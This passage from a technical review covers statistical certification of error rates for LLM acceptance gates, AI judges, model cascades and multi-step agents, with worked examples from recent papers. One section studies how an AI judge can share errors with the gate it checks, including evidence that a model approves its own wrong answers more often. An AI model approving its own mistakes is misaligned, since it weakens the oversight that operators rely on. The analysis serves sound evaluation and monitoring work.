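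The savings also depend on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten people, targeted labeling could do worse than uniform sampling. When they retrained the model after every 100 new answers, targeted labeling needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

Later work focuses on this weakness. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn the labeling probabilities from data instead of taking them directly from the scores. They choose the rule that gives the lowest variance within a class of smooth rules. Their data come from medical imaging, social science and protein research, and in one example they estimate how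 breast cancer subtypes vary between demographic groups. An operator with a 1% target would have to test how the method behaves when a sample contains ten errors.

### Labels for choosing between gates

Before certifying a gate, the company may have to choose between several success scores for the same model. Kuboyama (2026) studies how many labels this choice requires in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, a single-author preprint. The study compares scores by their accept-and-wrong rate averaged over all levels of coverage, a measure that Traub and colleagues proposed. The best score is the one that would have the lowest average if every case in a fixed pool were labeled.

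Two scores can rank the same outputs differently, and an error counts for more the earlier a score accepts it. Suppose score A accepts one of two drafts first and score B accepts the other first. If only one draft is wrong, the score that accepts the correct draft first does better, so comparing the scores requires labels. Comparing plain accuracy would require none, because both scores rank the same outputs and the accuracy is therefore equal.

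Kuboyama's procedure computes the difference between two candidates twice, first assuming that every unread label favors one candidate and then assuming that every unread label favors the other. It stops when the same candidate wins both times. Because this test covers every possible set of unread labels, the company can read labels in any order, even one that depends on earlier results. If the budget runs out first, the procedure returns the candidate with the smallest worst-case disadvantage, along with the size of that disadvantage.

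Some budgets are too small whatever order the company reads the labels in, and it can find this out before it labels anything. The labels it reads must account for at least half of the total difference between the rankings. If two rankings of the same answers are random and unrelated, the quarter of cases with the largest differences accounts for half of the total, so no budget below about 25% can work. Kuboyama proves that in this setting, with errors that are also random, half of the labels would be enough for someone who knew which ones to read. Any procedure that has to find that half reads nearly all the labels.

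The experiments compared four or eight candidates on nine datasets, for a total of 108 comparisons. A budget of 20% of the labels was too small in 96 of them. Even with hindsight, settling the choice took 56% to 57% of the labels on average. Reading only the cases where the candidates' answers differed was enough to settle every comparison of accuracy but none of the comparisons of gates.

Kuboyama also compared three common confidence scores for ten pretrained image classifiers, each on 10,000 images. Finding the best of the three took 68% to 91% of the labels. Finding one within 0.0005 of the best, on a measure that runs from 0 to 0.5, took 50% to 67%. The procedure needs this many labels because its answer must be certain for one pool of images. It doesn't estimate how the scores would do on new cases. A random sample and a statistical test would be the natural way to do that.

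A company that has already fixed the coverage can compare gates with fewer labels. Suppose two gates for the same model each accept 4,000 of 10,000 drafts, and 3,600 of these are the same. Errors among the shared drafts count equally for both gates, so the company only needs to label the 800 drafts that just one gate accepts. If employees find 6 errors among the 400 drafts that only gate A accepts and 16 among the 400 that only gate B accepts, A's error rate in this pool is lower by 10/4,000, or 0.25 percentage points. Those 800 drafts are not a random sample of what A accepts, so the company still needs to label new drafts for the certificate.

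## Certifying with labels from an AI judge

If an AI judge, rather than a person, labels the accepted outputs, the binomial bound applies to the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge checks 299 accepted drafts and flags none as wrong. The company can then claim with 95% confidence that the judge would flag at most 1% of accepted drafts. The share that is actually wrong may be much higher or lower. To work out that share, the company has to know how often the judge passes wrong drafts and how often it flags correct ones.

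### From the judged error rate to the true one

The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the judge flags a wrong draft, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a correct one. If p is the true accepted error rate, then

judged error rate = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p).

With p = 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the judge flags 0.90% + 1.98% = 2.88% of accepted drafts, and more than two thirds of the flagged drafts are correct. Solving for p gives

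p = (judged error rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For a judged rate of 2.88% and a TPR of 90%, the result depends heavily on the FPR:

| FPR | Implied true error rate |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 3.0% | below zero, so impossible |

The TPR matters much less because so few drafts are wrong. With the FPR at 2%, a TPR of 80% implies a true rate of 1.13%, and a TPR of 100% implies 0.90%.

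The company can estimate the FPR by having employees check drafts that the judge has also labeled. If the judge flagged 20 of 1,000 correct drafts, the exact 95% interval for the FPR is 1.2% to 3.1%. The true error rate could then be anywhere from zero to 1.9%.

Suppose the gate's true error rate is 0.5%, so the judge flags 2.44% of accepted drafts. To rule out a true rate above 1%, the company must show that the FPR is at least 1.56%, because a lower FPR would mean that more of the flagged drafts are wrong. If the FPR is 2%, this takes about 2,500 correct drafts with human labels, even if the company already knows the TPR and the judged rate exactly. Without the judge, the company needs only 913 human-checked drafts, with at most four wrong. Each plan succeeds about half the time, so using this judge nearly triples the human work.

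With an FPR of 0.05%, the judge flags only 0.5% of drafts, and the company no longer needs to know the FPR. It only has to show that the judge catches at least half of the wrong drafts. If employees find five wrong drafts and the judge caught all five, the lower bound on the TPR is 55%, which is enough. But at an error rate of 0.5%, finding five wrong drafts takes 1,000 checks on average, and the plain binomial test needs 1,049 checks if there are five errors among them. The two-part bound from the previous section needs only about 600 checks if the judge missed none of the errors among them. It limits the share of drafts that are both wrong and missed, so the company doesn't have to estimate the TPR.

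### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a test with these steps:

1. Employees and the judge label the same random calibration sample. The n₁ wrong outputs give an estimate of the TPR, and the n₀ correct ones an estimate of the FPR.
2. The formula converts the target α into a target for the judged rate, α′ = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).
3. The judge labels a much larger sample of N outputs.
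4. The operator issues the certificate if the judged rate in this sample is below

α′ − z·√( α′(1 − α′)/N + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ),

where z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. The three terms under the root are the sampling variance of the judged rate and the variances that come from estimating the TPR and the FPR.

Suppose the company has 2,000 human labels, including 10 wrong drafts, and 100,000 judge labels. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the converted target is 2.88% and the threshold is 2.34%. Almost 90% of the variance comes from estimating the FPR. A gate with a true error rate of 0.5% has a judged rate of 2.44% and passes only about 38% of the time, compared with 79% under the binomial test on the same human labels.

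Under Feng and colleagues' theorem, the chance of a false certificate can exceed δ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n₁, 1/√n₀ and 1/√N, with an unstated constant, although they describe the test as valid in finite samples. With 10 wrong drafts in the calibration sample, 1/√n₁ is 0.32, so the theorem gives no useful limit near 5%.

When errors are rare, the test can fail in the same way as the normal approximation in the previous section. In that section's example, the gate had a 1% error rate, and in 22% of samples the judge agreed with the employees on all 1,000 drafts. In those samples, the estimated TPR is 100%, the estimated FPR is zero, and both variance terms are zero. With a million judge labels, the judged rate of 0.95% is below the threshold of 0.98%, so the gate passes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and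 suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

Their experiments used much looser targets. The synthetic one had a 25% target, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Others tested small models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers may be unsafe. False certificates stayed near the 5% allowance. The test did better than human labels alone when the judge was good, and worse when it was poor. An idealized version, given the exact TPR and FPR, did better than every practical method. In the company's example, that version would need about 8,500 judge labels and no human labels for an 80% chance of certifying the gate.

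Feng and colleagues also derive when their test beats human labels alone. In large samples, it does so if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p) ] / ( p(1 − p) ).

The right side divided by the left is roughly the ratio of the number of human labels the test needs with a judge to the number it needs without one. The table gives this ratio for a judge with a TPR of 90% and a gate whose true error rate is half the target.

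| FPR | Target 25% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 0.2% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 0.68 | 5.5 |
| 6% | 1.05 | 16 |

At a 25% target, a judge that flags one correct output in twenty (a 5% FPR) still saves labels. At a 1% target, the FPR must be below about 0.2% to save labels. Even a judge with no false alarms must then catch more than 80% of the wrong drafts if the gate's true error rate is 0.5%, and more than 96% if it is 0.2%. The requirement rises because a safer gate leaves fewer wrong drafts from which to estimate the TPR.

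### Limits on the judge's error rates

With few human labels, the estimated TPR and FPR can be far off. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by restricting both rates to a plausible range. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the true error rate, and the TPR and FPR within those limits, that make the observed counts most probable. These are the number of examples in the small sample with each of the four combinations of human and judge labels, and the number the judge flags in the large sample.

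The limits can come from outside knowledge about the judge. In the experiments, they are 75% credible intervals computed from the same human labels. If a judge flagged 20 of 1,000 correct drafts, the interval for its FPR is 1.6% to 2.6%. With a judged rate of 2.88% and a TPR of 90%, the true error rate could still be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%.

The method is designed to trade some bias for a lower mean squared error. On toxic comments and on the safety of model answers, its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of unstratified competitors, roughly the reduction that 10% more human labels would give. A version with separate rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

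If the limits exclude the judge's actual rates, the estimate is biased, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that an error in the FPR shifts the estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in the TPR, or 99 times as much at p = 1%. In the company's example, fixing the FPR at 2.5% when it is really 2% would make the estimated error rate less than half of the true 1%. Shen and colleagues analyze fixed values for the two rates, but not intervals estimated from the same labels, and they provide no certificate.

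An operator could build a certificate on assumed limits for the judge's FPR and TPR. The certificate needs a lower limit on the FPR, so the operator would have to argue that the judge reliably makes enough false alarms. The more obvious assumption, that the judge flags at most 2.5% of correct drafts, does not cap the gate's error rate, because with fewer false alarms, more of the flagged drafts must be wrong. A lower limit on the TPR is easier to justify but matters less at a judged rate of 2.88%.

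### An audit of 200 verdicts

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, measured how often AI agents choose a suitable software tool when the list of tools contains misleading entries. Their judge combines fixed rules with a language model that sees a reference answer. They audited it on 200 outcomes, 40 from each of five tests, and it agreed with the human label on 186, or 93%. It accepted eight unsuitable choices (false positives) and rejected six suitable ones (false negatives).

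The reported chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) is 0.86, which implies that roughly half of the 200 choices were suitable. The FPR in this section's sense is therefore about 6% and the TPR about 92%. For a gate with a 1% error rate, such a judge would flag 6.9% of accepted outputs, and about seven in eight of the flags would be false alarms. To certify a gate with a true error rate of 0.5%, the "Noisy but Valid" test would need more than 15 times as many human labels as the plain test.

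The judge is too inaccurate for a 1% target even on the most favorable reading. At most 192 of the 200 choices can have been suitable, so the observed FPR is at least 3.1%, with an exact lower bound of 1.4%. Agreement on all 200 choices in the audit would not have been enough, because the upper bound on the rate of disagreement would still have been 1.5%.

Disagreement over the human labels also limits what the company could claim. Two annotators disagreed on 13 of the 200 outcomes (6.5%), and a third person had to decide those cases. At that level of disagreement, a 1% error rate means little until the company defines an error more strictly.

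Yeon and colleagues report upper bounds of about 20% on the agents' success rate in the two hardest tests. Counting the estimated missed errors as failures lowered these bounds to 18% and 15%. The audit was adequate for its original purpose, because the agents do badly either way. But a shift of two to five percentage points is larger than a 1% error target.

### Textual entailment as the judge

Lee, Kim and colleagues made an earlier attempt to extend human labels with machine labels in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They wanted to certify answers to open questions, where a correct answer can differ in wording from the reference. They count an answer as correct if it entails the reference, that is, if the reference must be true whenever the answer is.

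People label some of the answers for entailment, and a classifier trained to recognize contradictions labels the rest. Conformal prediction uses the human labels to limit how often the classifier mislabels, without assuming that it is accurate. The method then uses both kinds of labels to choose a gate, with a high-probability guarantee on the error rate among accepted answers. A strict target still leaves little room for mislabeling. Showing that the classifier mislabels at most 0.5% of answers takes 598 human-labeled answers on which it makes no mistakes, twice as many as the plain test needs for a 1% target.

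Using entailment also narrows what the certificate covers. An answer that names the right city but adds a false founding date still entails a reference that gives only the city, so it counts as correct.

### Judges that abstain when unsure

A judge's own verdicts can also be accepted selectively. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a judge rule on an answer only if the probability it assigns to "true" or "false" is decisive enough. Otherwise, the judge reads web search results and tries again. If the probability is still not decisive enough, the case goes to a person. The method sets both thresholds using a calibration set and the exact binomial bound.

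They tested four judges on two models' answers to four sets of 2,000 questions. With a target error rate of 20% on Google search questions, an 8-billion-parameter judge gave a verdict on 82% of the answers when it could use web search and on 7% when it could not. Average error rates among the verdicts stayed within the targets, which ranged from 5% to 25%. At the 5% target, no judge gave a verdict on more than 21% of the answers, and in more than half of the 32 combinations of judge, model and question set, the judge gave practically no verdicts.

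Two details weaken these results. The proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches many pairs of thresholds on the calibration labels. Badshah and colleagues report a Bonferroni-corrected variant separately. In the main results, the labels treated as true also come from another language model, which compares each answer with a reference. On the search questions, a 14-billion-parameter judge with a 15% target could rule on 56% of the answers under these labels, but on none when a correct answer had to match the reference exactly.

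The guarantee limits the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong, not the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose the judge gives verdicts on 80% of the company's accepted drafts, and employees correct everything it flags. If at most 0.5% of its verdicts are wrong, missed errors make up at most 0.4% of accepted drafts. To keep errors to 1% of all accepted drafts, the other 20% can have an error rate of at most 3%, and the company has to check a sample of them to show this. With a 5% failure allowance for each limit, the company needs 598 checks without a mistake for the verdicts and 99 for the other drafts. Without the judge, it could certify the gate with 299 checks without a mistake.

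### Errors that gate and judge share

The formulas in this section work only if the TPR and FPR are the judge's rates on accepted drafts. These may differ from its rates on all drafts, because accepted drafts are a selected group. Including held-back drafts could therefore bias the estimates, even though they contain many more errors to test the judge on.

Accepted correct drafts are probably easier, so the judge may raise fewer false alarms on them. Suppose its false positive rate is 2% over all drafts but 1% over accepted ones. If the judged error rate among accepted drafts is 2.88%, correcting it with the 2% figure gives an estimate of 1.0%, when the true error rate is 2.1%.

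Wrong drafts pass the gate when it gives them high success scores, and a judge with similar knowledge may miss the errors in those same drafts. Suppose 400 of 10,000 drafts are wrong, and the gate accepts 4,000 drafts, 40 of which are wrong. The judge catches 350 of the 360 wrong drafts that the gate held back, but only 10 of the 40 that it accepted. Its TPR is 90% overall but 25% on accepted drafts. With an FPR of 0.1%, it flags 0.35% of accepted drafts. A company that used the overall TPR would estimate the error rate among accepted drafts at 0.28%, although the actual rate is 1%.

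The extreme case is a gate that accepts a draft only if the judge approves it. If the same judge then checks the accepted drafts and gives the same verdicts, the judged error rate is zero whatever the true rate is. The TPR and FPR on accepted drafts are also zero, so the correction would divide by zero. Feng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the TPR is above the FPR.

Badshah and colleagues' results offer some evidence of shared errors. The table gives the share of correct verdicts without web search, over all answers, for two judges of the same size:

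| Questions | Qwen3-8B's answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | Same answers, judged by Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | Same answers, judged by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 77% | 78% | 72% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| PopQA | 44% | 68% | 61% | 64% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 68% | 65% | 64% |

On all four sets, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers less accurately than Llama-3.1-8B judged those same answers, and on PopQA it was less accurate than chance. On the larger Llama model's answers, the two judges were about equally accurate, except on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-8B was ahead. This pattern would fit a tendency of models to approve their own mistakes, but the study wasn't designed to test that. It also doesn't report the judges' accuracy on the answers that a gate would accept.

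With web search, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on its own answers rises to between 76% and 88%, within two percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's on every set. Search results give the judge information that the answering model didn't have, so the judge can catch mistakes that the two would otherwise share. The company would still have to measure the judge's TPR on accepted drafts, and at an error rate of 1%, people would have to check about 1,000 of them to find ten wrong ones.

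## Cascades and multi-step agents

Many systems chain several model calls, and how the errors combine depends on the structure. In a cascade, a cheap model either answers a query or passes it to a larger model, so each accepted answer comes from a single model. In an agent, a model does a task in steps, such as finding an order and then paying a refund, and one wrong step can spoil the result.

### How errors add up in a cascade

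Suppose the company drafts its replies with three models in a row. Each has its own threshold, and an employee handles the messages that all three hold back. Out of 10,000 messages:

| Model | Messages received | Drafts accepted | Wrong | Accepted error rate | Accept-and-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 30 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 5,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
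| Large | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Whole cascade | 10,000 | 9,000 | 80 | 0.89% | 0.8% |

At most one model accepts a given message, so the models' accept-and-wrong rates sum to the cascade's accept-and-wrong rate. The cascade's accepted error rate of 0.89% is the average of the models' accepted error rates, weighted by the number of drafts each model accepts.

A cascade with fixed thresholds can be treated as a single gate, so 299 accepted drafts without an error certify a 1% target for the cascade as a whole. Only about 33 of those drafts would come from the large model, and if its error rate were 2%, they would contain no error about half the time. To claim 1% for each model separately, the company needs 408 error-free drafts from each, or 1,224 in total, with δ split equally among the three models.

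### Splitting the error budget

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use this sum to give each stage its own limit. They split a limit α on the cascade's accept-and-wrong rate into budgets α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to α. The procedure uses separate labeled data for each of its three phases:

1. On the first set, try eight rules for splitting the budget. For each rule, search for thresholds that keep every stage within its budget, and keep the cheapest combination that is also acceptable in accuracy and cost.
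2. On the second set, pick the candidate with the lowest cost per correct answer, and freeze its budgets and thresholds.
3. On the third set, run the frozen cascade and count the wrong answers mₖ that stage k accepts among nₖ queries. The stage passes if (mₖ + 1)/(nₖ + 1) ≤ αₖ, the check from conformal risk control.
4. Deploy the cascade only if every stage passes. Otherwise, switch to a fallback chosen in advance.

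The eight rules come from switching three factors on or off. The first gives more budget to cheaper models, the second to stages that few queries reach, and the third to stages with a higher observed error rate. The second factor is one over the square root of the share of queries that reach the stage. Used alone, it would split a 1% budget for the company's cascade into 0.22%, 0.30% and 0.48%.

The medium model receives only the messages on which the small one was unsure, so testing it on random messages would understate its error rate. Sun and colleagues run the whole cascade on every certification query and divide each stage's total loss by the total number of queries, including those that never reach that stage. A query that the small model answers counts as zero loss for the other two. Each stage's losses are then exchangeable with its loss on a future query if the queries are exchangeable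 and the thresholds and generation settings stay fixed. If the company later moves the small model's threshold, it has to repeat the checks on the later stages too.

The guarantee limits the whole procedure's accept-and-wrong rate only on average, and a cascade that fails certification counts as zero in that average. With a budget of 1% and 999 queries, a stage with a true rate of 1.2% passes certification about 24% of the time.

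Splitting the error budget also raises the number of labels needed. If a 1% limit is split equally across three stages, each stage needs 299 labeled queries to pass, even with no errors, while a single check on the whole cascade needs 99. Sun and colleagues use a separate set of queries for each stage, but their proof only adds up expected values, so the same 299 queries could serve all three stages.

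### Three models at a 45% limit

The experiments used open models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on academic questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag). The main comparison uses a limit of 45%, at which both this method and a single check on the whole cascade passed on all three datasets. Costs in the table are relative to those of a cascade that routes by confidence without a guarantee.

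| Questions | Lowest limit that passed | Cascade at the 45% limit: accuracy, cost | Middle model alone: accuracy, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35% | 83.3%, 1.29 | 85.0%, 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 30% | 75.3%, 1.11 | 86.7%, 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 40% | 65.0%, 1.11 | 69.3%, 1.07 |

The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on every dataset, and its error rate was below the lowest error limit that passed. Compared with the single check, the method lowered the accept-and-wrong rate by 1.3 to 2 percentage points, or four to six questions in test sets of 300.

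On MMLU, the counts from the certification sets imply that the cascade accepted wrong answers on about 40% of queries, compared with 16.7% on the test set. The gap is too large to be chance, so the test questions, which the researchers sampled separately, were probably much easier. The two figures are close on the other datasets. The difference happened to make the cascade look safer, but it suggests the exchangeability assumption failed on MMLU.

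The separate budgets help identify the stage that causes a failure. At a 25% limit on GSM8K, the three check values added up to only 18.2%, but the largest model made 11 errors in 384 queries, one more than its budget allowed. The cascade failed because a stage can't use other stages' unused budget. A single check avoids this restriction, but it wouldn't show which model was closest to its limit.

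The limit also leaves out questions for which no stage accepts an answer. The cascade then returns the most confident answer it has generated, which does not count as an error even if it is wrong. This happened on three GSM8K questions, and the reported accuracy implies that all three answers were wrong. In the company's cascade, an employee handles these messages, so the limit covers everything sent without review.

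### A ten-step task with a 1% target

Suppose the company also has an agent that handles refund requests in ten steps, from reading the message to paying the customer. For now, a run counts as right only if every step is right. The company wants to certify with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs are wrong.

It can certify the steps separately. By the union bound, the error rate of the run is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so each step needs a target of 0.1%. If all ten certificates are to hold together, each gets a failure allowance of 0.5%. The number of error-free cases per step is then

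n ≥ ln 0.005 / ln 0.999 = 5,295.7,

or 5,296, which makes 52,960 labeled steps. The other way is to check whole runs, and 299 error-free runs are enough. Dividing the target by ten accounts for a factor of ten in the difference, and dividing δ for the remaining factor of 1.8.

The chance of passing differs even more. If the agent's true error rate is 0.5%, spread evenly over the steps, the chance that all 299 runs are correct is 22%. The chance that all ten steps pass tests that allow no errors is practically zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the company needs 1,941 runs if it tests whole runs, or more than 60,000 cases per step if it tests each step separately.

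Much of this sampling is needed because the company makes ten separate claims. If it only wants to claim that the ten error rates add up to at most 1%, 300 error-free cases per step are enough, provided that the samples are independent. If the rates added up to more than 1%, the chance that all 3,000 cases are correct would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, just under 5%. However, 300 cases per step only limit the error rate of any one step to about 1%.

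Separate certificates for each step are useful when something breaks or changes. They show which step makes the errors. Another workflow can also reuse a certified step, such as one that reads order numbers, if it receives the same kind of input. A certificate for whole runs applies only to the workflow the company tested, so if the company rewrites the prompt for step four, it needs 299 new runs. With step certificates, it must retest only step four and any later step whose inputs change.

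### Why step certificates don't transfer

The union bound holds however the steps depend on each other, but each rate in the sum must be the step's error rate within the assembled workflow. Suppose the step that matches a complaint to an order had an error rate of 0.1% when the company tested it on all messages, with every error in the hardest tenth. In the finished agent, a template answers the easier messages, so only the hardest tenth reaches this step. Its error rate there is 1%, which uses up the error budget for the whole run.

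Errors from earlier steps also change the inputs to later steps. A summary may pass its own test and still leave out the purchase date, which a later step needs to decide whether the refund is due. If the company tested the later step only on complete summaries, that step's certificate doesn't cover this case.

The probability that a run succeeds is exactly the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that agent developers often multiply the steps' ordinary success rates or confidence scores instead. Their counterexample is an agent with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product of their success rates is one quarter. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed only on heads, and never if one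 succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails.

At low error rates, assuming that steps fail independently gives almost the same run error rate as the union bound. Ten steps with error rates of 0.1% give a run error rate of 0.996% if they fail independently and 1%, the union bound, if no two fail on the same run. The bound is loose only when failures overlap. For example, if all ten steps fail on the same runs, the run error rate is 0.1%.

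To estimate the conditional rates in the exact formula, the company has to run the workflow and, for each step, keep only the runs with no earlier error. Fewer runs remain for each later step. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only 63% reach step ten without an error. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest that fitting an estimate to whole runs may be better when there are enough labels.

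The run is also the unit of sampling, just as the problem was for the mathematics answers. If errors affect whole runs, thirty error-free runs of ten steps count as 30 cases instead of 300, and the upper bound on the error rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Runs also need to be independent, which they may not be if the agent carries memory from one customer to the next.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a gate that sends some steps of a task to a small model and others to a larger one. It adjusts the confidence scores to be accurate on average over validation steps. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't bound the chance of sending any particular step to the wrong model, and that the method doesn't check whether steps within a run are exchangeable.

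### Using the weakest step as the run's score

A company can still use step scores to decide whether to accept a whole run. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) sets one threshold for all steps, so a run passes exactly when its worst step passes. Calibration then uses only the worst step score from each run and needs no union bound, but it requires scores for every step on the same calibration cases.

Kotte tested this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to a knowledge base and assigns them a type. The target was for at least 90% of runs to pass all three thresholds. With 1,000 calibration cases, 96.4% did, compared with 93.4% for thresholds based on the union bound and 86.5% for thresholds set separately for each stage.

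Kotte defines the three scores using only the model's confidence in its own predictions, so these figures don't measure how often its answers are correct. The 96.4% is the share of runs in which the model was confident enough at every stage. To certify an error rate, the company would still have to check accepted runs against the true labels.

Agents' own confidence may also be a poor score. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the runs.

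### A security agent with two steps

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured how step errors combine in software that investigates network attacks. A language model first sorts traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or denial of service, then identifies which of four variants an attack is. Each step produces a prediction set, a list of possible labels. The target was for both lists to contain their true labels in at least 90% of runs, so each step was allowed a 5% miss rate.

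Li tested six open models on denial-of-service attacks from one dataset and probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, from another. The table gives averages over the six models. Trajectory coverage is the share of runs in which both lists contain the true label.

| | Denial of service | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in step 1 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Misses in step 2 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Sum of the two | 10.1% | 6.8% |
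| Runs with at least one miss | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Trajectory coverage | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Correlation between misses | 0.01 | 0.58 |

Over both datasets, trajectory coverage averaged 92.7%. One of the 12 combinations of model and dataset fell just short of 90%, which chance can explain. The mean correlation was 0.30, but it was near zero for every model on denial of service and between 0.15 and 0.78 on probes.

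To find the source of the dependence, Li used different models for the two steps. The correlation on probes was 0.51, the same as with a single model in that experiment, and it vanished when the cases in the second step were shuffled. The same traffic is apparently hard for every model, so replacing the model in one step wouldn't make the errors independent.

An earlier version of the study reported a correlation of 0.78. In that version, the second step's label was the first step's label under another name, so both steps were bound to miss together.

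Knowing that errors overlap can tighten the bound. For two steps, the share of runs with a miss is exactly the sum of the two miss rates minus the share of runs in which both miss. Li compared two ways of using this with the union bound's 10%:

- With access to complete runs, an auditor can count the runs with a miss and apply the exact binomial bound. With 3,500 audited runs for denial of service and 1,376 for probes, the bound averaged 8.6%, or 13.7% lower than the union bound in relative terms. With only 397 and 109 runs, it was 12.4%, worse than the union bound.
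- If the auditor has only separate figures for the steps and their overlap, the result combines three confidence limits. This bound averaged 9.9%, a gain of 0.6%.

The gain was also uneven, as the direct audit gave a bound below 10% for all six models on probes but for only one on denial of service. The union bound's 10% holds on average over calibration sets, while the audit bound holds with 95% confidence for the calibrated agents Li audited.

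The lists in this study nearly always contained one label or none, and most misses were empty lists rather than wrong labels. An agent would have to call an analyst for these empty lists. The 10% target therefore mainly limits how often the agent has no confident answer, and gives little information about the error rate among accepted answers. The runs included only traffic from the two kinds of attack, so the study doesn't show how often the agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack.

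### Overlaps among more than two steps

Li shows that extending the two-step formula to more steps by subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower bound on the run's error rate. Suppose ten steps all fail on the same 0.1% of runs. The step rates add up to 1% and the 45 pairwise overlaps to 4.5%, so the formula gives −3.5%.

A valid bound subtracts only nine of the overlaps, chosen so that they link all ten steps without forming a loop. In this example, it gives 1% − 0.9% = 0.1%, the true rate. In general, pairwise overlaps don't determine how often at least one step fails. Li constructs two agents with three steps in which every step fails half the time and every pair fails together 27% of the time. At least one step fails in 73% of one agent's runs and 96% of the other's. The study's experiments cover only two steps.

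At a 1% target, proving that errors overlap takes more data than certifying the run. In the ten-step example, the company needs 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure, about ten times the 299 error-free runs it needs to certify the agent directly.

Lin and colleagues also found positive dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. After the first few steps, the share of runs still free of errors was higher for both models than the product of the steps' success rates. In chains of questions, they found a small positive dependence in only one of four settings. Positive dependence may therefore be stronger in agents whose later steps build directly on earlier actions than in chains of separate questions.

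### Agents that correct their own errors

So far, we have assumed that one wrong step makes the whole run wrong. But many agents can recover from an error by repeating a failed search, noticing that an order number doesn't exist or changing their plan. A run can then succeed despite a wrong step, so adding up the step error rates overstates the error rate of the run.

Suppose each of the refund agent's ten steps goes wrong in 1% of runs, and the agent repairs 98% of these errors before they do harm. The union bound on step errors is 10%, but at most 0.2% of runs end with an unrepaired error. No step could pass a test that requires an error rate of at most 0.1%. A test of whole runs counts only unrepaired errors, and the agent would complete 299 runs without one at least 55% of the time.

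The company could try to save the step certificates by counting a step as wrong only if no later action could make the run succeed. Lin and colleagues note that under this definition, a run succeeds exactly when every step does. But nobody can see during the run whether success is still possible. To label step three, an employee would have to work out everything the agent might do afterwards, which is harder than checking how the run ended.

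Some errors can't be repaired. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with emailing the wrong person. If the refund agent sends one customer's details to another and then corrects the address, the final state of the order looks right. An employee who checks only that state would label the run correct, so a whole-run certificate needs labels based on the full record of the agent's actions. The gate also has to act before the first irreversible step, because holding back the run after the payment doesn't prevent the error.

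## Subgroups, changing traffic and model updates

A certificate on the accepted error rate applies to the average over traffic like that in the calibration set. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when the traffic mix changes. They ran three small language models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from school tests. They accepted an answer if the model's probability for it was above a threshold, which they set with an exact binomial bound for a 10% error target at δ = 5%.

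They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's own confidence. The calibration set contained equal parts of each, while the test set was half hard, a third medium and 17% easy. Over 500 random splits, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded 10% in 47% of the splits for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. When they defined difficulty by another model's confidence, the error rate exceeded 10% in between 31% and 39% of the splits.

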